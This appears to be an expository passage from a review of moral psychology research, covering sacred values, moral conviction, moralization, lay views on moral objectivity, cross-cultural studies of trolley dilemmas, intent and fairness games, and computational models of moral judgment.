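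All the participants opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about. The researchers called them moral absolutists if they also rejected compromise no matter how much it would benefit their people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees. The absolutist settlers would never give up part of the Land of Israel.

Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic deal required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In place of the money, the third had Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

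The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. Absolutists seem to have seen the money as an attempt to buy something that nobody should sell. In two of the six experiments, the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity rather than money, and this also backfired.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. When the other side gave up something sacred, the odds that settlers would strongly support violence fell to a quarter of their level under the basic deal. If 40% would strongly support violence under the basic deal, for instance, about 14% would with the concession. Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack roughly halved. The concession did not make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so they were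 probably not treating it as a practical advantage.

The evidence for symbolic concessions is a little weaker than these figures suggest. The effect on settlers' average support for violence was borderline (p of about 0.06), although the effect on extreme support was clearer. The researchers also could not assign people to be absolutists, so absolutists may differ from others in other relevant ways, such as how much they trust foreign governments that offer money. Approving a deal in a survey is also easier than giving up a home. Still, the same pattern appeared in groups on opposite sides of the conflict.

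Political leaders made similar demands in interviews that Ginges and colleagues quote. In 2006, a Hamas spokesman said that Israel should apologize for 1948, and that talks about the right of return could follow. A former Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

A value can become sacred within a fairly short time. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes research by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues on Iran's nuclear program, which had become sacred to some Iranians. Offering them material benefits to give it up seemed likely to backfire too.

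### What moral conviction adds to a strong attitude

The psychologist Linda Skitka measures moral conviction by having people rate their own position on an issue, such as abortion. They rate how far it reflects their core moral beliefs and how closely it is connected to their sense of right and wrong. Skitka lets people decide for themselves whether an issue is moral, whereas Turiel decided in advance that hitting is a moral matter and clothing is not.

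People may call an attitude "moral" when they mean only that it is very important to them. In 2005, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis therefore controlled for the strength of an attitude, such as how extreme or important it is, and found that moral conviction still predicted how people treated those who disagreed with them. People with more moral conviction wanted less to do with those people, whether as friends or as the owner of a local store, and sat further away from them. Groups that disagreed on a moral issue showed less goodwill and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling it. Skitka and Bauman reported in 2008 that moral conviction also predicted voting in American presidential elections, on the left as well as the right.

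Moral conviction therefore helps people take part in politics and makes it harder for them to live with opponents. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), a review of research from psychology and neuroscience, says that moral conviction can motivate a commitment to justice but links it to dogmatism, intolerance, vigilantism and violence. The review is mainly about beliefs that people hold with great certainty and regard as absolute and universal. Many people who score high on Skitka's questions may not hold their beliefs this way, so it would be wrong to expect the same harms from all of them.

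Moral foundations theory may be better at predicting which side people take on an issue than whether they see their position as a moral one. Someone can support strict immigration laws because she values authority, yet regard them as a practical matter. Teas, Hanson and colleagues (2024) drew this conclusion in *Values in Context*, after testing whether the theory explains which attitudes become convictions. If conservatives care more about loyalty and authority, for example, their convictions should depend more on those concerns. Across five studies with 3,327 people and four political issues, they found political differences, but these varied from issue to issue and often did not match the theory.

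### How issues become moral

Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, use "moralization" to mean the process by which a morally neutral activity becomes a moral matter. Their main example is smoking in the United States, which changed within a few decades from a personal preference into something many people condemned. Evidence that smoke harms bystanders meant that an existing rule against hurting others applied to smoking. Disgust may also have mattered. In a 1999 survey by Rozin and Singh, disgust at smoking was a better predictor of seeing it as immoral than the belief that it is harmful.

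To study the effects of moralization, Rozin and colleagues compared 36 people who first gave up meat for moral or ecological reasons with 26 who did so for their health. The moral vegetarians were much more disgusted by meat (d of about 0.9) and gave more reasons for avoiding it, including some unrelated to morality or health. Yet they disliked its taste, smell and appearance no more than the health vegetarians did.

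Moral vegetarians also seemed to avoid more kinds of animal food, but researchers planning a replication recalculated this difference from the published figures and found that it was not significant. A reviewer confirmed the recalculation, according to the peer-review record in Nuijten (2025), *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism*. The problem may be only a misprint. The original paper reports a standard deviation of 9.6 for the moral vegetarians' scores, but scores on a scale from 9 to 27 with an average of 23.8 cannot have a standard deviation much above 7. A value of about 3.6 would roughly reproduce the original result.

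Comparing vegetarians cannot show whether disgust leads people to moral vegetarianism or follows from it. Fessler and colleagues (2003), in *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption*, reasoned that if disgust comes first, easily disgusted people should eat less meat. In a survey of 945 adults, they ate more than others. This suggests that many moral vegetarians come to find meat disgusting after deciding that eating it is wrong.

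In *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019) followed people while their views were changing. In their model, people are more likely to moralize an issue when they feel moral emotions such as guilt, or notice that the issue falls under a principle they already hold. Enjoyment of the activity, pressure to conform and convenient excuses make them less likely to moralize it. In the first of three studies, they surveyed students up to three times during a psychology course whose professor often discussed animal suffering, and 611 students answered at least one survey.

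Students moralized eating meat more when they felt more guilt, disgust and similar emotions about it, and when the lectures made them think about their own moral values. They moralized it less when they found meat tastier. Emotions and the link to existing values each still predicted moralization when the researchers analyzed all the influences together. Of the 135 students whose changes could be classified, 48 came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue, 40 already saw it that way, and 47 hardly changed.

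This is better evidence than a single survey, but the study had no comparison group without the lectures, and some students may have told the professor's colleagues what they thought the colleagues wanted to hear. An experiment that Feinberg and colleagues describe comes closer to showing a cause. In 2017, Wisneski and Skitka found that disgusting pictures related to abortion strengthened people's moral convictions about it, while equally disgusting pictures unrelated to abortion did not. The pictures that had an effect concerned the issue people were judging, unlike the bitter drinks in the failed experiments on disgust.

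### Whether people think morality is objective

Feinberg and colleagues also write that people experience their moral convictions as objective truths, like 2 plus 2 equals 4. Whether studies find this depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

In 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people whether statements about scientific facts, ethics, social conventions and taste could have a correct answer. They also told participants that someone disagreed with them, and asked whether that person was mistaken or whether perhaps neither of them was. Participants treated ethical statements as much more objective than matters of taste or convention, and almost as objective as facts, but their answers varied by issue. They tended to see a right answer about robbing a bank to pay for a vacation, but did so much less often about abortion, even though many had strong opinions on it. People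 can therefore hold a strong moral conviction without believing that the issue has an objectively right answer.

Goodwin and Darley did not say where the person who disagreed came from, and participants may have imagined someone like themselves. In 2011, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues varied that person's background. In one of their stories, a man kills his child because he finds the child unattractive. Two judges disagree about whether this was wrong, and participants rated how far they agreed that at least one judge must be mistaken. They tended to agree when the second judge was a fellow student. They agreed less when he came from an isolated warrior tribe, and tended to disagree when he was an extraterrestrial who cared only about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe. Students in the United States and Singapore gave similar answers.

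Sarkissian and colleagues conclude that people are relativists, who think that moral truth depends on a culture or way of life, but that they notice their relativism only when they imagine very different cultures or ways of life. But participants may have answered as they did because they thought a being that cares only about pentagons would not mean the same thing by "wrong" as a human does. If so, the being and the human do not disagree, and neither has to be mistaken, even if morality is objective.

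In 2020, Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright published studies with redesigned questions. They explained what it would mean for morality to be objective, checked that participants had understood, and let them choose between several rival views, including that moral truth depends on culture, that it depends on the individual, and that moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false. Most answers rejected objectivity, and many participants favored different alternatives on different questions.

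The studies disagree partly because the same answer can have several meanings. Suppose a woman says that someone who approves of killing the child is mistaken. She may mean that there is a fact he has got wrong, or she may only be repeating that the killing was terrible, which a relativist could also say. Questions about shocking acts may therefore make people look more objectivist than they are.

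The opposite error can happen with abortion, where someone may believe there is a correct answer but be unsure what it is. Asked whether she or her opponent is mistaken, she may choose "perhaps neither" to mean that she cannot tell. Her answer then counts as rejecting objectivity, although she is only uncertain. This could explain part of the difference Goodwin and Darley found between abortion and bank robbery.

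Pölzler and Wright's design reduces both problems by asking about objectivity more explicitly, but the list of options can also affect the result. If a question has one objectivist answer and four others, people who choose at random will reject objectivity 80% of the time. Comprehension checks make random answers less likely, but may also exclude the kind of people whose views the researchers want to know. Lance Bush and David Moss argued in 2020 that most participants do not interpret questions about objectivity as researchers intend. Many people may have no settled view about objectivity until they have to choose one on a questionnaire.

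## How moral judgment and fairness vary between societies

Students in the United States and Singapore gave similar answers when Sarkissian and colleagues asked them about moral disagreement. But students in two rich countries are a small part of humanity, and most psychology experiments have used an even narrower group. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, which found that 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, which have 12% of the world's population, and 68% from the United States alone. In the leading journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology students.

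### The argument against relying on WEIRD samples

Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparisons between populations on topics from visual perception to moral reasoning, and found that results often differed a lot, with WEIRD participants often at one end of the range. They concluded that researchers cannot justify a narrow sample by assuming that people everywhere respond alike or that the people in the sample are typical of the species.

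They imagine that scientists had run all their economic experiments with the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane give strangers unusually little money in these experiments, while Americans give unusually much. Scientists would worry about generalizing from the Tsimane to everyone, so they should worry just as much about generalizing from Americans.

Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share many psychological traits, but argue that experiments on WEIRD people cannot reveal which ones. Their argument does not show that any particular finding fails elsewhere. They could only review topics on which someone had compared populations, and striking differences may be easier to publish than similarities. Researchers therefore have to test each finding separately.

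Societies can differ in their verdicts, in how much weight they give to a particular factor, or in what they treat as a moral matter. Suppose people in three countries rate two ways of killing one person to save five, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). In country A, the average is 7 for throwing a switch and 5 for pushing someone. In country B, the averages are 5 and 3. People in B give harsher verdicts, but pushing lowers approval by two points in both countries, so people in A and B give it the same weight. In country C, the averages are 7 and 3, so people there agree with A about the switch but give pushing twice as much weight.

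Societies also disagree about which acts are moral matters at all. Shweder's participants in Bhubaneswar considered it a moral offense for a widow to eat fish, while people in many other places would consider it a personal choice. Researchers learn little about such disagreements from most large comparisons, because they choose the cases in advance.

### Trolley cases around the world

The largest survey of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

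The researchers grouped countries with similar preferences into three clusters. According to Sophos' *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018), the Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin American countries and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two.

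Visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations. Coverage was also uneven, with only 130 countries having at least 100 responses, according to MIT News.

Critics also object that the website made visitors choose between two groups of victims, with no option to say that the car should treat everyone alike. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, offered people that option, and most took it. A forced choice can make a minority's preference look like the preference of the whole group. If 90% of people think age should not matter and answer at random, and 10% always spare the young, the young will survive in 55% of decisions.

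The Moral Machine team replied that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their answers. If they had, age would have had little influence on the results, but it had a lot. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, the team also pointed out that an option to treat people equally can be worded in very different ways, which may affect how many people choose it. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence about whom people would spare if forced to choose, but weak evidence that they want cars to make such distinctions.

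The same website offered three traditional trolley cases: Switch, Footbridge and Loop, which is Thomson's case of a side track that leads back to the main one. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analyzed answers from 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% approved of the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Approval followed this order in all 42 countries.

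The overall level of approval varied much more. Americans approved of sacrifices far more often than people in China or Japan, but that comparison exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States was among the most approving Western countries and China and Japan were among the least approving Asian ones.

Awad and colleagues link these differences to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. Approval of the three sacrifices tended to be higher in countries with more relational mobility (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries). The researchers suggest this is because people distrust those who approve of such sacrifices, and losing someone's trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace. The correlations remained when they accounted for national income, individualism and religiosity. But the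 correlations came mostly from the Asian countries (only six, the reported statistics imply), and the evidence that people distrust those who approve comes from Western societies. About a third of the participants were young, college-educated men, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations.

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) is a registered report of a study in 45 countries that repeated Greene's 2009 experiments on personal force. The study aimed to separate the effect of personal force from the effect of harm as a means. Participants read one version of a trolley dilemma and a similar one about a speedboat, and rated the sacrifice from 1 to 9.

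The main analysis used strict criteria that excluded 80.6% of the 27,502 people who completed the survey. The most common reason was that people already knew such dilemmas (53%). Others found the material confusing, failed an attention check, or were not native speakers of the survey's language.

The table shows the results for the trolley dilemmas, using the Moral Machine's three clusters. The last two columns give Bayes factors for the interaction between force and intention, that is, for whether force lowers approval more when the death is a means of saving the others. A Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit the hypothesis that an effect exists than the hypothesis that it doesn't. Bago and colleagues required a value above 10 to conclude that there was an effect and below 0.1 to conclude that there was none.

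| Cluster | Effect of personal force (d) | Effect of harm as a means (d) | Interaction, strict criteria | Interaction, including people who knew the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 0.64 | 9.4 | 3.1 million |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.70 | 150 billion | More than 10³⁰ |

Personal force and using the death as a means each lowered approval in every cluster. Under the strict criteria for including participants, the interaction between these two factors was clear only in the West. In the speedboat dilemmas, this was true regardless of which participants the researchers included.

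This does not show that the interaction is unique to the West, because the Southern and Eastern samples were too small. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 people in each cluster to test it, but they had only 690 in the South and 323 in the East, compared with 2,971 in the West. A Bayes factor of 0.6 is compatible with an effect or with none. When they included all participants, the interaction became clear in the East too, at least for the trolley dilemmas. Misunderstanding may also have hidden it, since 19% of Eastern participants found the material confusing, compared with 9% of Western ones.

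Bago and colleagues predicted that force and intention would matter more in collectivist countries, where people supposedly feel more guilt and shame. The planned tests were inconclusive. An exploratory analysis of all participants moderately supported the prediction in one set of dilemmas, but not strongly enough to rely on.

Most participants were young, educated and online, and none belonged to hunter-gatherer societies. Evidence on such cases from small-scale societies is scarce. In a 2010 study of a rural Maya community in Mexico, Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser found that people judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, as Westerners do, but did not judge harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions. The first distinction may therefore be more widespread than the second.

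### How much intent matters

Many Western studies have found that people judge intentional harm much more harshly than accidental harm. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this with 322 people in eight small-scale societies, a village in Ukraine and Los Angeles. Participants heard about a man who hit someone, stole a bag, poisoned a well or ate forbidden food. Depending on the version, he acted on purpose or by accident, or had a motive or a reason not to do it. In the poisoning story, for example, he put insecticide in the water either knowing it was poison or believing it was safe.

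Across all ten societies, intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by about 5. It multiplied them by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for eating forbidden food. Intent made the most difference in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba, who herd animals in Namibia, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. People there, and among the Hadza of Tanzania, judged accidental poisoning about as harshly as deliberate poisoning, even though they considered the harm severe.

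Participants also judged a man who hit someone for one of several reasons. Self-defense and necessity, such as having to get past someone to put out a fire, greatly softened judgments in virtually every society. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in Los Angeles but no excuse on Yasawa. No society excused a man because he sincerely believed that hitting weak people was good for them.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that people almost everywhere may therefore believe in some form of moral objectivity. That does not follow, because someone who thinks moral truth depends on culture can still condemn a man who breaks the rules of his own community.

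The results count against the claim that people everywhere rely heavily on intent when they judge harm. They support the weaker claim that people in every society consider a person's reasons for acting in some situations.

In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published by Cognition and Culture, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the answers are comparable. Words such as "punish" and "on purpose" may not have exact equivalents in every language. The theft in the story also involved strangers, while nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Yasawans gave mild answers to all four kinds of story, perhaps because they thought it proper to choose the middle of the scale. Clark Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain much of the variation, but that systematic data are worth having even before anyone can explain them.

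Sperber's suggestion about the middle of the scale cannot be the whole explanation, because Yasawans did judge the man less harshly when he acted in self-defense. In a later study, *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, McNamara and colleagues (2019) found that indigenous Yasawans judged accidental harms more harshly than Fijians of Indian descent or North Americans did.

One possible reason is a norm, reported in several Pacific societies, against speculating about what other people think. When the researchers drew participants' attention to thoughts before asking for their judgments, Yasawans' judgments changed more than other people's. This suggests that Yasawans can consider intentions but often don't, though priming experiments like this one have often failed to replicate.

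In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues propose a broader explanation. Where extended families control marriage, residence and mutual duties, people can seldom choose whom they deal with, so they may gain less by studying others' motives. Families may also keep the peace more easily by paying compensation for any death, whatever the killer intended. Curtin and colleagues reanalyzed the ten-society data and found that people gave less weight to intent where kinship was more intensive. But ten societies are very few for such an analysis, especially since the two Western ones differ from the rest in wealth, schooling and law as well as kinship.

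They also searched anthropologists' accounts of 146 societies for rules that impose the same penalty whether or not someone meant to cause harm. Of the 38 societies with relevant information, 16 had at least one such rule, usually about killing. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) reply that these rules are limited to particular matters. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings disaster on everyone even if the couple did not know they were related. But the same people readily distinguish killing a neighbor's chicken by accident from killing it on purpose. Western law has similar exceptions, such as fines for drivers who did not know they were speeding.

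Barrett and Saxe conclude that the importance of intent depends on the situation, not on a general cultural habit of considering or ignoring other minds. The ten-society data only partly support this, because the effect of intent varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between kinds of offense (0.25). Barrett and Saxe emphasize a larger figure, but it measures how much societies disagree about how bad each offense is, not about how much a lack of intent excuses it. There is strong evidence against the idea that some peoples ignore intentions altogether, though some may still give them less weight on average.

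### Dividing money with strangers

Economists study fairness with simple games played for real money. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers part of a sum to an anonymous responder. If the responder accepts, the two players divide the money as proposed, but if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

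In the dictator game, the other player cannot refuse the offer, so the divider has no reason to be generous out of fear of refusal. In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker watches one player divide money with another and can pay to have the divider fined. For example, if the players are dividing $100, the onlooker receives $50 and can spend $10 of it to take $30 from the divider. She gains nothing by doing this, so her choice measures how much she wants to punish unfairness toward someone else.

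Researchers need more than one game. Suppose proposers have $100 to divide, and people in a town refuse low offers much more often than people in a village. A proposer's average earnings are the amount he keeps multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts.

| Offer | Accepted in the town | Proposer's average earnings | Accepted in the village | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
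| $10 | 30% | $27.00 | 95% | $85.50 |
| $30 | 60% | $42.00 | 98% | $68.60 |
| $50 | 100% | $50.00 | 100% | $50.00 |

A completely selfish proposer would offer $50 in the town and $10 in the village. An equal split in the town might therefore come from fairness or from prudence. If the same proposer also gives away $50 in the dictator game, fairness is the better explanation.

In industrialized societies, proposers in the ultimatum game typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders often refuse offers below about 30%. By the 1990s, some researchers took this as evidence of a universal, evolved sense of fairness. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. No society's results matched the model of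 pure self-interest, but the Machiguenga almost never refused an offer, however low.

The researchers found higher offers in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family to make a living. The full report followed in 2005, and a second project studied another set of societies with all three games. In the dictator game, Americans gave nearly twice as much as the Hadza or the Tsimane. In the ultimatum game, the offer that earned the proposer the most was five times as large among Americans as in most other societies. People in every society were more willing to punish as divisions became less equal, but how much they punished varied greatly.

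In analyses published in 2010, people made higher offers in economic games if their society bought more of its food instead of growing or hunting it. Members of world religions, such as Islam or Christianity, also made higher offers. Each link held when the researchers accounted for the other. Larger communities punished unfairness more. Henrich and colleagues argue that norms of fairness toward strangers developed along with markets and large settlements. On this view, American generosity in the games reflects rules for dealing with money and strangers rather than human nature alone.

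The correlations cannot show what caused what. Trade may teach people to treat strangers fairly, but people who already do so may also find it easier to trade. Henrich and colleagues accept influence in both directions. Local conditions may matter too. In 2011, Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace reported on a different cooperation game in 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, one people in central India. The villages differed in how much their members cooperated about as much as whole societies had in earlier studies, so a researcher who visits one village per society could mistake a local difference for a cultural one.

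Researchers also dispute what the games measure. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that people in different societies may interpret the games differently without differing deeply in their psychology. In the 2001 study, for example, the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there creates a duty to repay it, so they may have refused generous offers from an unknown person to avoid that burden rather than to punish unfairness. The Hadza share meat widely in camp but give little in the games, so low offers do not show that people are stingy in daily life.

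Henrich and colleagues report that attempts to explain refusals of high offers as confusion have failed. They could also answer that seeing an offer as a gift that creates obligations is itself a cultural difference. That is a reasonable answer, but it would mean that the games show which rules people apply to an unusual transaction with a stranger, rather than how much they value fairness.

### Moral duties to family and strangers

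*Moral Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2022) measures moral universalism, the degree to which people believe that their moral obligations extend equally to everyone. As part of the 2020 Gallup World Poll, nearly 64,000 people in 60 countries imagined dividing the equivalent of $1,000 between two others, such as a friend and a stranger from the same country. This removed the self-interest present in the dictator game, where people divide money between themselves and a stranger. Unlike the trolley surveys, the poll used nationally representative samples.

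Participants in China, India and Israel gave strangers 26% of the money on average, while those in Ethiopia gave 46%. People also differed greatly within countries. About a quarter of all participants divided the money equally every time, while 17% never gave the stranger more than a fifth. Participants favored relatives more than they favored people who only shared their religion.

Cappelen and colleagues found that people in richer countries tended to be slightly less universalist, contrary to what psychologists had often assumed. This was partly because people in many African countries gave strangers relatively large shares. The finding is compatible with the results from economic games, because someone may give up a lot of her own money for a stranger and still think she owes her brother more. But it shows that generosity in the dictator game is a poor measure of impartiality. Other results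 fit Henrich's broader view better, such as the finding that universalism was lower in countries with tight kinship networks.

Experience of democracy may increase universalism. Within the same country, people who had lived under democracy for more of their lives tended to be more universalist, after Cappelen and colleagues accounted for age. Migrants from more democratic countries also tended to be more universalist than other migrants living in the same place. These comparisons are better evidence than a correlation between countries, but migrants and generations also differ in other ways, and the researchers call their evidence tentative.

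Someone might favor a friend because they think it is right, or because they like the friend and give in to temptation. To distinguish these explanations, Cappelen and colleagues randomly assigned some people to say how they would divide the money if they did what they considered morally right. Their average answers were almost the same as those of people who were simply asked to divide it. The researchers infer that differences in how people divide the money mostly reflect moral disagreement. This is plausible, but because the money was imaginary, both groups may have described what they thought they should do.

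Younger people and women were more universalist in almost every country, but other Western patterns did not hold elsewhere. In Western Europe, the United States and Australia, city dwellers with a college education were more universalist than their compatriots, while elsewhere they were less so. In rich Western countries, universalists were more likely to support immigration and redistribution. The link between universalism and political views was half as strong in rich countries outside the West and very weak in poorer countries.

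### Which regularities hold widely

The direction of an effect seems to generalize better than its size. People in all three clusters of countries were more reluctant to sacrifice someone when doing so required personal force, and people in virtually all of the ten societies accepted self-defense as an excuse. But the share of people who would push the man, the extent to which a mistake excuses a poisoning and the amount people think a stranger should receive all vary between societies. Associations between moral views and other traits may be the least safe to generalize, since the Western link between universalism and politics hardly appears in poorer countries.

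Differences in what counts as moral remain the hardest to measure. Dumbfounding occurs outside the West, but the 25-population questionnaire did not allow reliable comparisons between countries on purity, and Barrett's team decided in advance to treat forbidden food as a moral matter. Evidence is also scarcest for small-scale societies, where the WEIRD critique matters most. Trolley studies cover many countries but few of these societies, so nobody knows whether personal force affects moral judgments among people such as the Hadza.

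## Computational models of moral judgment

Intent, personal force and the number of lives at stake all affect moral judgments, but knowing this is not enough to predict what people will decide when these influences conflict. A computational model describes a judgment as a calculation. To build one, researchers have to specify what people represent about a case, how they combine that information, and what verdict follows in untested cases. Process dissociation and the CNI model also use equations, but researchers classify the dilemmas before applying the equations, so these models do not explain how people recognize that an act is harmful.

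### Moral grammar

People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. Similarly, most people distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, but few can state the distinction. Mikhail (2007) builds on this comparison in *Universal moral grammar* and proposes that people are intuitive lawyers who unconsciously apply two legal rules to trolley cases. One forbids intentional battery, which is harmful contact with someone who has not consented. The other, the principle of double effect, can permit harm as a side effect.

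Before people can apply these rules, they have to work out the structure of the act. In Mikhail's account, they determine which events caused which, identify the good and bad effects, and assume the agent is aiming at the good one. Anything on the causal path to the good effect is a means, and anything on a separate branch is a side effect. Hitting the man in Footbridge is therefore a means of saving the five, while hitting the workman in Switch is a side effect.

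The model shows how a quick judgment can depend on a detailed analysis of an act. It explains disagreement less well. A rule that simply permits or forbids an act should give everyone the same answer, but people in the 42-country study disagreed about Loop. Mikhail argues that moral grammar is partly innate, because children seem to know more than anyone has taught them, but he claims only modest support for this. People may also have learned rules they cannot state.

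### Learned aversion and planning

Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, explains in a different way why an act can seem wrong whatever its results. He borrows from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. In "model-free" learning, the learner stores a value for each action and updates it after each experience. In its simplest form, the rule is:

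new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for hitting, each scolding counts as a reward of −10, and the learning rate is 0.2. The value falls to −2 after one scolding, −3.6 after two and −4.9 after three. The child now dislikes hitting without thinking about why. A "model-based" learner instead uses knowledge of causes to predict where each action would lead, and chooses the action with the best expected outcome. On Cushman's account, Footbridge is difficult because a learned aversion to pushing people conflicts with a plan that would save more lives.

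Cushman's account avoids a weakness in the contrast between emotion and reason. Knowing that five is more than one does not motivate anyone to act, so a person who wants to save the five must also care about them. Cushman therefore thinks that both processes involve feeling and thinking, but that one attaches value to actions and the other to outcomes.

If people value actions in themselves, even pretend violence should feel bad. In 2012, Cushman and colleagues had people simulate harmful acts, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Participants' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar harmless movements. Nobody expected any harm, so expected harm cannot explain the reaction. In a later study, people who said they would be upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage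 knife were more likely to reject sacrificing people in moral dilemmas, even when the two tasks were two years apart. Being upset at seeing a football player break his leg predicted these judgments weakly or not at all.

Crockett (2013) makes a similar proposal in *Models of morality* but adds a third, "Pavlovian" system of reflexive responses to rewards and punishments. Such reflexes may stop people from thinking a plan through once it leads to something unpleasant.

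Ayars (2016) objects that people learn to avoid many actions without thinking them immoral. A child who burns her hand on a stove learns not to touch it, but does not conclude that touching it is wrong. Ayars also finds little evidence for one of the theory's main predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments. Learned aversion may therefore contribute to moral judgment, but it cannot by itself explain what makes a judgment moral.

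### Weighing features

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used choices from the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars. Their model describes each outcome by the features of those it would save, such as how many are young, old or crossing on a red light. Each feature has a weight. To find the value of an outcome, u, the model multiplies each weight by the number of characters with that feature and adds up the results. The probability that someone wants the car to swerve is then:

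P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(swerve) − u(stay)))

The probability of swerving is 50% when the two outcomes have the same value, and approaches 0% or 100% as the difference grows. Suppose a visitor gives each person a weight of 0.5, adds 0.4 for a child and subtracts 0.3 for anyone crossing on red. Swerving would save three adults who are crossing on red, and staying on course would save two children. The values are 3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.6 and 2 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 1.8, so the probability of swerving is 23%. If the adults had a green light, the value of saving them would be 1.5 and the probability would rise to 43%.

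A session on the website had only 13 cases, which is too few to estimate a visitor's weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that individuals' weights vary around a group average. If someone's answers provide little evidence of how much they value doctors, the model relies more on the group's weight for doctors. The researchers fitted the model to people's first eight choices and used it to predict the other five. Its predictions improved as they increased the sample from 4 people to 128, because each person's answers helped estimate the weights of the others. Visitors took longer over choices for which the model's prediction was close to 50%.

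The weights show what influenced people's choices but not why. Someone may favor children out of affection or because children have more years left to live. The model also includes only features that researchers thought of. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) describes a way to look for missing features by training a machine-learning system on the same choices. If that system predicts some choices much better than the simple model, the simple model has probably left something out.

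### Working out what someone intended

A model that only adds up the value of outcomes cannot distinguish a means from a side effect. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) start with an influence diagram, which shows an agent's options, the events each would cause, and how much she values them. To test whether the agent intended an event, they remove it from the diagram and check whether her best choice changes.

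In Switch, the bystander would still throw the switch if doing so did not kill the workman, so his death is a side effect. She would have no reason to throw it if the five people were not on the main track, so she intends to save them. In Loop, if the trolley did not collide with the one man, it would go on to hit the five and she would have no reason to turn it, so she intends to hit him. But she would make the same choice if he survived the collision, so she does not intend to kill him.

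Observers often have to guess what an agent wants. If Hank turns a trolley away from one stranger and toward two, he may want to kill them. If the one person is his brother, there is a more innocent explanation. The model estimates the probability that Hank intended harm, converts it into a score from 0 to 1, and combines this with a similar score for lives saved and lost:

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

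Suppose Hank kills one person to save five, and the probability that he intended harm is 10%. Both scores are about 0.8, so the model predicts that about 80% of people will call his act permissible. If he kills two to save one, and the probability of harmful intent is 50%, the prediction falls to about 24%.

The researchers asked 100 people about 11 versions of the side-track case, and the model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers. However, they had adjusted the model to fit those answers, which makes the correlation less impressive. For Loop, they compared the model's predictions only with the general pattern in earlier studies. The model also does not include personal force, so it cannot explain why more people approve of the sacrifice in Loop than in Footbridge.

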